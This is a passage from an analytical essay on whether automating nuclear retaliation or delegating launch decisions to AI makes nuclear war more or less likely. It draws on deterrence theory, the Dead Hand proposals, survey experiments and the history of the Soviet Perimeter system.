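The payload largely sets the scale of the harm, whoever or whatever triggers it. A nuclear warhead under careful human control can kill far more people than an autonomous rifle with terrible software, so the warhead should normally be the greater worry. People who see human decisions as the main risk often infer that campaigns about autonomy focus on the wrong property of the weapon.

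This is a valid comparison of different weapons, but it does not settle how two ways of controlling the same weapon compare. Any change in the probability of use matters more when the payload is larger. If delegation raises the annual chance of use by 0.1 percentage points, it adds an expected 0.01 deaths a year for a weapon that would kill ten people and 1,000 for one that would kill a million.

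The common objection that autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians is weaker when the weapons are ones of mass destruction. A drone that mistakes a farmer for a fighter kills someone a better drone would have spared, but a large warhead exploding over a city kills soldiers and civilians alike, however accurately it identifies them. Better target recognition would therefore do little to make an autonomous city-destroying weapon acceptable, and poor recognition does not make it worse than the same weapon under human control.

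Distinguishing civilians can still matter earlier, when a person or machine chooses the aim point. A warhead aimed at warships in mid-ocean might kill very few civilians, so a machine that picked a port instead would do much more harm. In the delegation-risk view, the main errors are misjudgments about whether an attack is happening at all, which are just as serious when the payload kills indiscriminately.

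### Delegation as a human choice

A machine can launch missiles only because people built it, set its conditions for launch and switched it on. A mistaken automatic launch is therefore the result of a human decision too, which is a good reason not to blame the machine and excuse its owners. But if every possible launch counts as a human decision, the human-decision view becomes true by definition and no longer helps to compare the risks. The comparison depends on whether a choice made years earlier is as good as one made during the crisis.

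The person deciding in the crisis knows more. Take the older warning system discussed above, with 0.1 false alarms and 0.001 real attacks a year. Assume that relations between the two countries are in crisis 5% of the time, that 90% of real attacks would come during a crisis, and that false alarms are equally likely at any time. Then

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{alarm, calm}) = \frac{0.0001}{0.0001 + 0.095} \approx 0.1\%$$

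$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{alarm, crisis}) = \frac{0.0009}{0.0009 + 0.005} \approx 15\%$$

A rule that says "launch on any alarm" treats these two situations alike.

Even a more careful rule might not require looking beyond the sensors, which was necessary to recognise a false alarm in November 1979. Someone had loaded a training tape into a working US nuclear command computer. Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have taken the simulated attack for a real one, because a realistic tape contains the data that a real attack would produce.

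Deciding early has advantages. Officials in peacetime can take months, consult widely and test their reasoning, while a leader in a crisis may be frightened, angry or exhausted. Singer's own account of hurried decisions gives this some support. But a government can get most of these benefits by writing careful plans and still letting a person depart from them.

A leader might also be able to switch the system off when a crisis began, so leaving it on would be a new human choice. That would narrow the gap between the two decisions if there were time to reconsider. But the leader might worry that switching it off would look weak, or might not realise that a crisis had begun until the machine responded.

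### How AI could act through human judgement

If people judge badly in a crisis, AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it has no authority to launch weapons. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin defend this view in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026). They argue that AI can give leaders information that exploits known weaknesses in human judgement, even when the information is true.

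One of these weaknesses is "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings tend not to keep pace with the number of victims. Another is a narrow focus on whatever seems most urgent. Saving troops or ending a war is easy to picture, while ruined harvests and mass starvation may seem vague and remote, so leaders can give them too little weight.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a major city could end sooner, with no more American troop deaths. The strike was supported by 31.6% of those told it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians and 27.6% of those told it would kill 2 million, a difference of only four percentage points for twenty times as many deaths.

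The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, so people did care about the difference once they could see it. But total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40%, mostly for the smaller strike. Slovic and Lin think the option of killing 2 million people made killing 100,000 look attractive by comparison.

These figures are a poor guide to what a president would do, because the respondents were members of the public answering questions about an imaginary war, and support seems to depend heavily on the scenario. An essay on the history site Bunk describes a 2017 study by political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino in which a majority of Americans supported killing 2 million Iranians when 20,000 US troops were at risk. The effect of comparison is more worrying, because presidents also choose from lists of options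 that others have prepared.

AI could soon help to prepare those lists. The Arms Control Association warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus that leave out more creative responses. If a program added a very destructive strike for completeness, a smaller nuclear strike might look moderate, even if the casualty estimates for both were accurate. Human staff officers could do the same thing. The experiments found this weakness in people but did not test AI, so they don't show how much AI would worsen it. Slovic and Lin expect AI to worsen it partly by delivering so many warnings, images and reports so quickly that no one could digest them.

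On this view, as on Singer's, people will probably make the final decision, but the danger lies in how threats are assessed and options are presented. Unlike a simple version of the human-decision view, it implies that the same warhead under the same president could become more dangerous when AI prepares the briefing.

### Sorting the uses of AI

Lin's 2025 article gives a way to decide which uses of AI in nuclear forces are worth the risk. Lin writes that "no serious proposal" has emerged to let a computer make the launch decision. A 2019 proposal would have given AI a role in launching US weapons, so whether Lin is right depends largely on what counts as "serious". At the other extreme are harmless uses, such as autocomplete in an officer's word processor. Lin focuses mostly on the uses in between, including maintenance, planning, sensor data and advice to commanders.

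Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky in these cases. The table shows how they apply to a fairly safe use that Lin recommends and to automatic launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles have landed.

| Condition | Predicting which parts will fail | Launching on warning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have small consequences | Usually a minor inconvenience | Possibly a nuclear war |
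| Civilian companies do something similar | Yes, airlines do | No |
| People have time to review the output | Usually days or weeks | A few minutes at most |
| People can check the output against clear facts | Yes, by inspecting the part | Perhaps only once missiles land |
| Everything else works if the AI fails | Yes, crews can use a fixed schedule | Only if officers can take over |
| Something can limit the damage | Yes, ordinary inspections | Not once a ballistic missile has gone |

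Weighing the costs and benefits of each use of AI separately leads to much the same conclusion about automatic launch as the delegation-risk view, because automatic launch does badly on nearly every condition, but it is more permissive about other uses. Lin even thinks AI could strengthen human control by helping to prevent people from using the weapons without authorisation. For example, it could flag signs that someone with access to nuclear weapons has become unreliable, or recognise authorised staff from the way they walk. But Lin shares the concern that a leader in the loop may have only a machine's unchecked assessment to go on.

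Missiles in silos are vulnerable to a first strike, so a government may feel it has to launch them on warning. Lin points out that a country without such missiles would have less to fear from a mistaken warning, whether an AI or a person made the mistake. This supports the view that human decisions are the main risk, since a government's choice of weapons can reduce the danger from software errors.

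Another of Lin's examples is harder to place on either side. In it, an AI has authority to attack satellites with conventional weapons. If those satellites served an enemy's nuclear forces as well as its conventional ones, the enemy might take the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike and decide to strike first. People would still control every nuclear weapon, but giving an AI authority over conventional weapons would have made them more likely to use a nuclear one.

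### Why a second strike is easier to automate

Singer's political argument is strongest for a first strike. Whether to start a nuclear war depends on what a government wants, what it thinks its enemies intend and what else it could do, and leaders are unlikely to give a machine that choice. Retaliation needs less judgement. A government can decide in advance to answer a nuclear attack, so that a machine only has to detect whether one has happened, for instance from nuclear explosions on the country's territory and a loss of contact with its leaders.

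The reader who questioned Singer on AI advice also made this objection, citing the Soviet Perimeter system as a precedent. *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?*, an opinion piece from the Pacific Research Institute, gives a motive for such a system, since an enemy would gain nothing by killing China's leaders if their deaths set off an automatic nuclear strike.

A leader's attachment to power could then favour delegation. A leader who is alive and in contact with the armed forces gives up authority by letting a machine decide, but one who expects to die in the first minutes of a war gives up very little, and may see the machine as the only way to make sure the order is carried out. Singer's observation that leaders are confident in their own judgement is consistent with this, because the machine would be following a judgement they had already made.

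The distinction is clearest when the machine launches only after nuclear explosions have occurred. A system that launches on warning may also be intended for retaliation, but a false warning would cause it to strike first.

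## The case that automatic retaliation strengthens deterrence

A threat of nuclear retaliation deters an attacker only if the attacker expects the victim to carry it out. The attacker might doubt this for two reasons. The attack might destroy the victim's weapons, leaders or communications and make retaliation impossible. Or the leaders might survive and decide against it, since killing millions of people in the attacking country would save nobody at home and could bring another round of strikes. Supporters of automatic retaliation argue that it removes both doubts, because a machine would launch the weapons even if the leaders were dead or unwilling to retaliate.

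In the example at the start, making a country's retaliation certain reduced the expected harm only if it also cut the chance of an attack by more than a tenth. The case for automation therefore depends on how much more it would deter a potential attacker.

### Giving up the choice

In his 1966 chapter *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling begins by distinguishing threats that people readily believe from threats that sound like bluffs. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but some French people doubted that the United States would fire missiles at Russia to defend France, since Russia could fire back. Stating the intention more forcefully would not have settled the matter, because governments bluff, and even sincere ones change their minds.

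Schelling's remedy is to remove the option to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight if the enemy keeps coming, so the enemy can no longer hope the army will run, and only the enemy can still avoid a clash. Schelling argues that even an arrangement that forced a country to carry out a ruinous threat would not be crazy, provided the enemy understood it and had control over its own actions.

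Both conditions fail in the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*. As Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner, recounts in a book excerpt published by WTTW, the Soviet leader in the film installs a machine that will destroy all human life after a nuclear attack, but has not yet told anyone. An American commander then sends a bomber without the president's permission, and its one bomb sets off the machine. The Americans could not take the machine into account because they did not know it existed, and the president could not control the commander who triggered it.

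Leaders have sometimes claimed that their retaliation would be automatic without building a system to make it so. In 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks into Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling thought such displays could have some effect but did not want American deterrence to depend on them. A government that wants to appear responsible cannot easily appear impulsive as well.

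### Whether a leader can intend to retaliate

The philosopher Gregory Kavka doubted that a leader without an automatic system, or some other way to make retaliation unavoidable, could always resolve to retaliate. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) argues that a leader might have excellent reasons to intend retaliation, because the intention would prevent a war, and yet be unable to form that intention. Kavka thought that a rational and morally good person who knows that retaliating would be wrong cannot sincerely plan to do it.

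Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) isolates the logical problem from the moral one. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You would receive the money in the morning and keep it even if you never drank the toxin. Most people would gladly drink it for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will already either have the money or not, so drinking will only make you ill. Kavka concluded that if you foresee this, you cannot form the intention, because intending to act requires a reason to act, not just a reason to have the intention.

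David Gauthier, another philosopher, disagreed in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). He argued that people should assess the threat and its execution together, as one policy. If the policy gives the best expected result, even allowing for the chance that the threat fails, then it is rational both to adopt it and to carry it out. Someone who would always reconsider at the last moment could never make the threat sincerely, and would do worse as a result.

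But once a country has suffered a nuclear attack, its policy of deterrence has failed, and its leader is deciding whether to kill a great many people for no benefit, not which policy to adopt. Gauthier later gave up much of the original position. *Assure and Threaten* (1994) argues that a plan is worth carrying through only if doing so leaves the person better off than never having adopted it. Keeping a promise can pass that test after the other side has kept its own, but carrying out a nuclear threat that failed to deter does not.

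Automatic retaliation avoids the dispute. Kavka's puzzle forbids outside arrangements that would force you to drink, such as hiring someone to punish you if you don't, because they would make the problem easy. A machine that launches automatically is such an arrangement. Deterrence gives the leader a reason to switch it on, and the leader never needs a reason to retaliate. If Kavka is right about intentions, the machine is more valuable, because a rational leader may have no other way to make the threat sincere.

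Automatic retaliation strengthens deterrence only if the leader cannot switch the machine off. A leader with an off switch and enough time to use it would again have to ask why the retaliation should go ahead. Removing the switch solves that problem, but then nobody can stop a launch that begins by mistake.

Automatic retaliation also raises a moral difficulty. Finkelstein (2022) argues in *Threats and Preemptive Practices* that it can be permissible to threaten harm that it would be wrong to inflict, as when a commander threatens an enemy with disproportionate retaliation. If people are in charge, the commander can still decline to carry out the threat. Switching on a machine both makes the threat and arranges for it to be carried out, so anyone who defends the machine on these grounds also has to defend the killing that would follow if deterrence failed.

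Unlike the perfectly rational leader in these puzzles, a real leader might retaliate out of anger or a sense of duty, or to follow existing plans. Even an attacker who is fairly sure that retaliation would be pointless can't rule it out.

### How likely retaliation has to be

Schelling (1980) developed a theory of this uncertainty in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He points out that a threat can work even if it is not certain to be carried out. If one person in a boat tells another, "Row, or I'll drown us both," the other will not believe it. But if the first person starts rocking the boat, it might capsize even though neither of them wants it to.

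The purest version of this argument is Schelling's imaginary box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, with a small, known chance of setting off a total war, and the owner cannot stop it until the enemy gives in. The owner never has to decide on war, so the threat doesn't depend on the enemy believing that the owner would choose it. Schelling adds in a footnote that the tactic may be less risky the more automatic the box is, because the enemy gains nothing by holding out to see whether the owner will back down.

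Most of Schelling's examples don't involve a machine. A limited war, or forces on high alert, can get out of control through panic, false information or misunderstanding, and both sides know it. A government's imperfect control over its own actions therefore already provides some of the deterrence that a machine would.

How much is enough depends on the attacker's stakes. If an attacker gains $G$ from the attack and loses $L$ when retaliation follows, the attack stops being worthwhile once the chance of retaliation $q$ satisfies

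$$q > \frac{G}{L}$$

Suppose an attacker would gain 10 units and lose 100 if the victim retaliated. If the probability of retaliation is $q$, the attacker's expected gain is $10 - 100q$, which is negative when $q$ is more than 10%. The table compares a country whose forces are easy to disable with one whose forces are not. All the figures are invented.

| Country | Chance of retaliation: people decide | Chance of retaliation: automatic | Attacker's expected result: people decide | Attacker's expected result: automatic |
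|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forces easy to disable | 5% | 90% | +5 | −80 |
| Forces hard to disable | 60% | 95% | −50 | −85 |

Automation prevents an attack on the first country. It makes no difference for the second, because an attacker who expects to lose 50 units is already deterred. The second country therefore takes on the risk of an accidental launch without gaining any deterrence.

The 10% threshold is less sharp in reality because attackers differ. A government convinced that its enemy is about to strike may think it has 70 units to gain by going first. A 60% chance of retaliation would not stop it, but a 95% chance would. Schelling similarly argues that if burglars' motives vary widely, each increase in the chance of punishment deters a few more of them. But some burglars steal for fun, and automatic retaliation would not deter a leader who, like them, does not weigh gains against losses.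 So automation can add a little deterrence above the threshold, mainly against unusually desperate attackers who are still calculating.

Greater certainty also has a price. Schelling compares a threat to a watchdog that sometimes bites people who aren't trespassing, and supposes that the more eagerly it bites trespassers, the more often it bites everyone else. Say that the chance of an accident is $\alpha q$, where $\alpha$ measures how accident-prone the arrangement is. In a dispute over an ally's territory, a defender might score a successful threat at +1, letting the attacker win at 0 and a nuclear war at −99. If the attacker will back down, the threat is worth

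$$(1 - \alpha q) \times 1 + \alpha q \times (-99) = 1 - 100\alpha q$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.05, a threat that is just over 10% likely to be carried out is worth about 0.5. A threat that is certain to be carried out is worth −4, which is worse than making no threat. Schelling concludes that the best threat is the weakest one that is enough to deter.

A supporter of automation could reply that a good machine, unlike a watchdog, might be almost certain to respond to a real attack and almost certain to do nothing otherwise. If $\alpha$ were 0.001, the certain threat would be worth 0.9, only slightly less than the weak one. The nuclear war would also look less bad by comparison if the alternative were the defender's own destruction rather than the loss of an ally's territory. This reply depends largely on whether anyone can build such a machine and know that they have.

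### Kahn's doomsday machine

The most famous automatic deterrent is a hypothetical system that Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, devised in order to reject it. He described it in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which Air Force Magazine excerpted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). The United States would bury a device that could kill everyone on Earth and connect it to a computer with hundreds of sensors around the country, all for perhaps $10 billion. The computer would set off the device if five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States.

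Kahn also described a more ambitious model, the "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine". Its computer monitors world affairs and enforces a published list of acts that the Soviet Union must not commit. The flaw is that the Soviet Union would hurry to build its own machine and publish its own list. The first rule on each list would probably forbid the other side from having a doomsday machine, so the two countries could not obey both lists.

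According to the Hudson Institute, a think tank Kahn helped found, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine is exceptionally frightening and inexorable, but Kahn judged it "not sufficiently controllable" and noted the possibility of coding errors. It gives deterrence the best chance of working, but if deterrence fails, it kills too many people, too automatically. Kahn thought most decision-makers would rather surrender or accept a large risk of surprise attack than buy one.

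Part of this objection is to the device's power to kill everyone, which makes it worse than an ordinary arsenal whoever controls it. Kahn said that putting people in charge of it would not make it acceptable. An automated missile force is closer to what Kahn called the "Homicide Pact Machine", with which an attack automatically leads to the destruction of both countries. Kahn thought this machine had many of the same drawbacks in a less extreme form, but was more dangerous in one way, because policymakers no longer found the idea bizarre.

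### An American dead hand

*America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, by the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019), makes the best-known argument for building an automatic system. *Strangelove redux*, the report in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was about this proposal. The name “Dead Hand” comes from the Soviet Perimeter system, which could pass on launch authority if an attack killed the leadership.

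Like Singer, Lowther and McGiffin worry about shrinking warning times. They expect hypersonic cruise missiles to leave perhaps six minutes between launch and impact, and they think cruise missiles that are hard to see on radar might give no useful warning. An enemy might then hope to kill the president or destroy the communications network before any order went out. They propose that the president choose responses in advance and let AI detect the attack, decide which response fits and direct the forces.

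They considered three alternatives:

- The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for instance by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. This means accepting that many Americans would die before any response.
- It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. They call this contrary to American values but possibly better than destruction.
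- It could place fast-arriving weapons near its enemies, so that they felt the same time pressure and agreed to arms control. If one nuclear power refused, a race would follow.

They acknowledged weaknesses in their own option, writing that the failures of AI "are numerous" and that a system could not learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, the way programs learn the board game Go. They said they mainly wanted the problem of shrinking decision time to be taken seriously, whichever solution the country chose.

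Lowther and McGiffin (2024) give a more detailed version in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. They propose that a newly elected president meet with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each of a range of possible attacks. They consider this an improvement in itself, because presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and would otherwise face the decision for the first time with less than ten minutes to make it. If an attack came, the system would find the choice that best matched it. In manual mode it would show that choice to the president, and in automatic mode it would authorise the launch. During a crisis the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy that it was on.

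Several algorithms of different designs would assess the same data to guard against errors, and a person would decide if the algorithms disagreed. This reduces false alarms as long as the algorithms make different mistakes, but it also makes retaliation less certain. If three algorithms each recognise 95% of real attacks and their misses are independent, all three will recognise only about 86% of them. In the other 14%, the decision goes back to a person who has too little time to make it, which is the situation the system was meant to avoid.

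In automatic mode, the system would also launch on warning of an attack, so a false alarm could set it off. A system that launched only after detecting nuclear explosions would be safer and would still retaliate if an attack killed the country's leaders.

In *Whither Skynet*, published a few weeks after Lowther and McGiffin's article, the weapons analyst Luke O'Brien (2019) argues that the threat has changed much less than they suppose. Over a long flight, the Avangard glider is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so leaders would have more time, even if they could not tell where it would land. Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten coastal cities but can't reach Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the headquarters for American nuclear forces. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. Some American missile submarines are always at sea,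 where a surprise attack on the mainland would not reach them.

O'Brien's other main objection is that the system's data would be unreliable. Before a war, an enemy has a strong incentive to feed false data to American sensors. Once fighting starts, satellites and communications links are likely to fail, since they also serve conventional forces and make good targets. In Go, by contrast, the positions of the stones are never in doubt. A system that reacted strongly to missing or strange data could start a nuclear war. O'Brien asks how a system that tolerated such data would do any better than the people it replaced.

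Several older methods would protect a country's ability to retaliate without automating the decision. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, backup communications and an Air Force One that can refuel in flight. Submarines could also carry a "letter of last resort", as British ones do, with the leader's instructions in case the government is gone. The letter has the main advantage of the peacetime decisions that Lowther and McGiffin want, but a person still opens it and decides whether the time has come to use it. Schelling argued in an air force magazine that forces able to survive an attack also help a country deal with false alarms and accidents, because it need not react at once.

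With missile submarines at sea, the chance of American retaliation is very likely far above what would deter any attacker who weighs the costs, so automatic launch would add a risk of accidents and hardly any deterrence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues more generally that the more confident a country is in its second strike, the less reason it has to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. The argument for automatic launch is stronger for a country with a few missiles in known places and one vulnerable capital, though such a country would probably do better to hide its missiles if it could afford to.

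### Getting others to believe in the machine

Unlike an army burning the bridge behind it, setting a retaliation system to automatic is a commitment the enemy cannot see. A government could announce that its system was on automatic but leave it on manual, or turn it off once the crisis became frightening. Automation therefore replaces doubt about whether leaders would retaliate with doubt about whether they really switched the system on.

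The enemy may not need much convincing. Take the country in the table whose chance of retaliating is 5% under human control and 90% under automatic control. If the attacker thinks there is a probability $c$ that the machine is on, retaliation looks more than 10% likely when

$$0.9c + 0.05(1 - c) > 0.1$$

which holds once $c$ is above about 6%. A claim that the attacker considers very probably false would be enough. This helps the case that automation deters, but it weakens the case for building anything, since a government could get the same deterrence from a bluff and run no risk of an accidental launch. The bluff has its own danger if a frightened rival responds by building a real machine.

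### Testing an automatic threat on the British

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz produced the only direct experimental evidence on whether a nuclear threat works better when a computer will carry it out. They circulated their results as *Out of the Loop* (2025) and published them in *International Organization* as *Delegating Destruction* (2026).

Participants read that in 2030 Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would give the final order, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence confirm the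 threat in both versions, and in the automatic one they also confirm that the system is on.

The participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, and the chance that it would use one by mistake even if NATO did not cross it. They also said whether they would support crossing the line. In the first study, in September 2023, 800 British adults each read one of the two versions, assigned at random. The second, in February 2024, repeated this with about 1,060 adults and dropped the statement that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override. In October 2024, 117 members of Parliament read both versions, in random order.

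| Effect of automating the threat | First public study | Second public study | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Also higher | No significant change (38.5% to 39.1%) |
| Perceived chance of use by mistake | Up over 13 points | Also higher | No significant change (26.3% to 28.2%) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant change | About 9 points lower |

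In the first study, 20% of people strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automatic, compared with 10.9% when it was not. Automation had no significant effect on how threatening people found Russia, or on their support for military spending or nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to make people more hostile, which would have been a disadvantage for Russia. They suggest that any explicit nuclear threat, automatic or not, had already shifted these attitudes about as far as they would go.

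Automation made the members less willing to defy Russia, although they did not think it made nuclear use more likely, either deliberately or by mistake. This is odd because, under the threshold calculation, their choice should not have changed. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The members may have felt less sure of their estimates when the opponent was a computer that nobody could bargain with, and backed down to avoid the worst case. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automatic threat would be easier to cite to voters as a reason for giving way. The experiment tested neither explanation. The 9-point effect might also be partly chance, since only 117 members took part and the effect did not appear in the second public study.

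Explicitly threatening nuclear use had a clearer effect than automating the threat. Participants first read a version in which Putin warned NATO off without threatening nuclear use. After this warning, 35% of the public in the first study thought nuclear use was more likely than not if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56% after an explicit threat, automated or not. On a seven-point scale of members' unwillingness to cross the line, an explicit threat under Putin's control raised the score by 0.39 points over the vague warning, and automating the threat added 0.18. A leader could therefore get most of the effect on these members by making an explicit nuclear threat without automating it.

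Even then, between 42% and 47% of the public in the first study supported defying an explicit threat. Many of them evidently cared enough about Estonia or NATO's promise to accept a substantial risk, or did not weigh the decision that way.

A survey cannot show how a cabinet would behave with real missiles pointed at it. Its members would have days to argue, consult allies and read classified intelligence, and they could make threats of their own. The scenario also removed the hardest question, whether the machine was on, by telling participants that it was. Their fears of an accident do not measure how often a real system would fail. The threat protected an invasion, so the experiment did not test Lowther and McGiffin's argument, which is about preventing a nuclear attack on one's own country and still rests on theory.

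### Automatic threats in the service of aggression

The Estonian scenario matters because committing to automatic retaliation works for an invader as well as a defender. A later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), contrasts the scenario with Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built to answer an American first strike. A state could instead seize territory and use an automatic threat to deter other countries from intervening.

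Automation may even help an invader more than a defender. People already tend to believe that a country would retaliate for a nuclear attack on its own cities, so automating that response would add little credibility. They find it much harder to believe that a government would start a nuclear war to keep land it had seized, because its enemies could destroy it in return. That doubt protects countries like Estonia, and a machine that would launch regardless of whether its owner survived could weaken it.

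An invader's automatic system would also be harder to make safe than a purely retaliatory one, which can wait for nuclear explosions on its own country's soil. Few other events resemble those explosions. The Russian system in the experiment had to respond to missiles or strike aircraft, so it would have to distinguish an attack from an exercise, a patrol or a radar fault. If NATO responded with its own automatic threat, to be carried out unless Russia withdrew, the situation would resemble Kahn's rival lists of forbidden acts, and each side would be relying on the other to give way first.

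## Whether any state would hand over a nuclear launch

As far as the public record shows, no government has ever let a machine order a nuclear launch without a person's approval. This fits Singer's prediction that leaders will keep the decision for themselves. But Soviet engineers designed a system that would have launched automatically, and two senior officials reportedly approved the design before a marshal rejected it. Leaders have also been willing to give the decision to other people in advance. The system that the Soviet Union did build could pass it to a few officers in a bunker, and American presidents gave similar authority to their commanders.

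### How Perimeter was meant to work

The Soviet Union developed Perimeter in the 1970s and early 1980s so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, uses the name only for the rockets that carry the launch order. Most writers use it for the whole arrangement, which had five steps:

1. Leaders activate the system in a crisis. In peacetime, the equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order. If an attack seems to be under way, the leaders can send a "preliminary command" that enables it and authorises a reserve command post to order a launch under certain conditions.
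2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory by measuring light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure.
3. The system checks for a working link to the General Staff, the military high command.
4. If there have been explosions and the link is dead, authority to launch passes to duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If the officers order a launch, command rockets take off from hardened silos and transmit launch codes to the surviving missiles as they fly over the country.

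The last step worked in a test on 13 November 1984, according to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), which drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. A radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order in flight to a missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew towards the Kamchatka peninsula. Blair reported that in a real war the missiles would fire without help from their local crews. The officers in the bunker would therefore be the last people able to refuse.

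Accounts differ on what happens if the link to the General Staff still works. Thompson (2009) writes in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* that the system shuts down if 15 minutes to an hour passes with no further signs of attack, on the assumption that someone is still alive to give orders. Horowitz and colleagues describe a similar waiting period, after which authority passes to the bunker unless someone sends an order to halt. Leaders who survived an isolated explosion and sent no order to halt would therefore keep control in Thompson's account but lose it in Horowitz and colleagues'.

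In either version, a satellite error like the one Petrov faced could not by itself lead to a launch. Leaders might activate the system because of the error, but its sensors would detect no explosions.

### Whether a fully automatic version existed

Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general and former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, gave the first detailed testimony in a 1992 interview, which Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. He said that the system would launch every remaining missile even if all the leaders were dead, with "no need for anyone to push a button". The system was switched off and would be turned on only in a crisis.

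Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, contradicted this nine months later. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger, and that his institute's director and the Communist Party secretary in charge of military industry had approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it, and nobody ever built it. According to Surikov, Akhromeev was following the advice of Korobushin, the general who had said the system existed.

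Others say the bunker was staffed but disagree about the crew's role. Blair wrote that a small team would carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build Perimeter, told Thompson that the team could launch but did not have to, and that the high command had rejected several fully automatic designs before 1985. The journalist David Hoffman similarly said in an interview with Daily Kos (2009) that the Soviets drew up plans for full automation and then decided it was too risky.

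Podvig's evidence is probably the best, because it includes Soviet documents as well as memories. Soviet officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode that they would switch on when tension was high, while warning the adversary that they had done so. The idea did not win enough support among the leadership, and the command system never operated that way. Podvig adds that outsiders do not know how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had.

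The Soviet Union most likely designed a fully automatic system, considered it seriously and turned it down. Singer could fairly count this as support, since even a government that feared an American first strike rejected full automation. But if Surikov is right, the decision depended on a marshal and one trusted adviser, and a different marshal might have agreed with the officials who had already approved the system. The stated objection was the risk, and political leaders' reluctance to share power, which Singer emphasises, doesn't appear in these accounts.

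It is hard to say how much protection the officers offered. They would be alone underground, with sensors detecting nuclear explosions, no answer from Moscow, and a checklist of what to do next. When Thompson asked Yarynich whether he would launch in that position, he replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

### Perimeter today

In September 2026, several news organisations reported that Russia had revived the system. *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (Danwatch, 2026) used millions of procurement documents to describe secret building work at a command centre inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. *Russia Has Modernised the "Perimeter" Nuclear Retaliation System* (Esina, 2026), published in the Russian government newspaper, relayed the finding that large amounts of building material went there between 2018 and 2024. It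 also quoted the nuclear weapons specialist Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks Russia is worried about growing American capabilities.

Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, accepts that Russia has significantly upgraded the system but denies that it has revived it, because Russia never switched it off. He sees no sign that the basic principles of Russian command and control have changed, and regards a command centre that can survive an attack as a normal part of any nuclear force. Purchases of building materials can show that Russia has made the bunker larger or stronger, but not whether the people inside still make the launch decision.

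### Why the Soviet Union built it and kept it secret

People who worked on Perimeter say its main purpose was to restrain their own leaders. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". A leader who was sure of retaliation could wait to see whether a warning was real, rather than launch at once for fear of losing everything in the first strike.

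The effect could be large. Let $p$ be the chance that a warning is real and $q$ the chance of still being able to retaliate after waiting. Let $V$ be the value a leader places on retaliating for a real attack, and $C$ the harm of launching by mistake. If an immediate launch would certainly succeed, it is better than waiting only when

$$p(1-q)V > (1-p)C$$

In the earlier example, an alarm during a crisis had a 15% chance of being real. If waiting left only a 10% chance of retaliation, the leader would launch at once only if retaliating mattered more than about 6 times as much as avoiding a mistaken war. If Perimeter raised the chance of retaliation to 90%, retaliating would have to matter more than about 57 times as much. A reliable way to retaliate later would reduce the pressure to launch at once even if a human made the decision.

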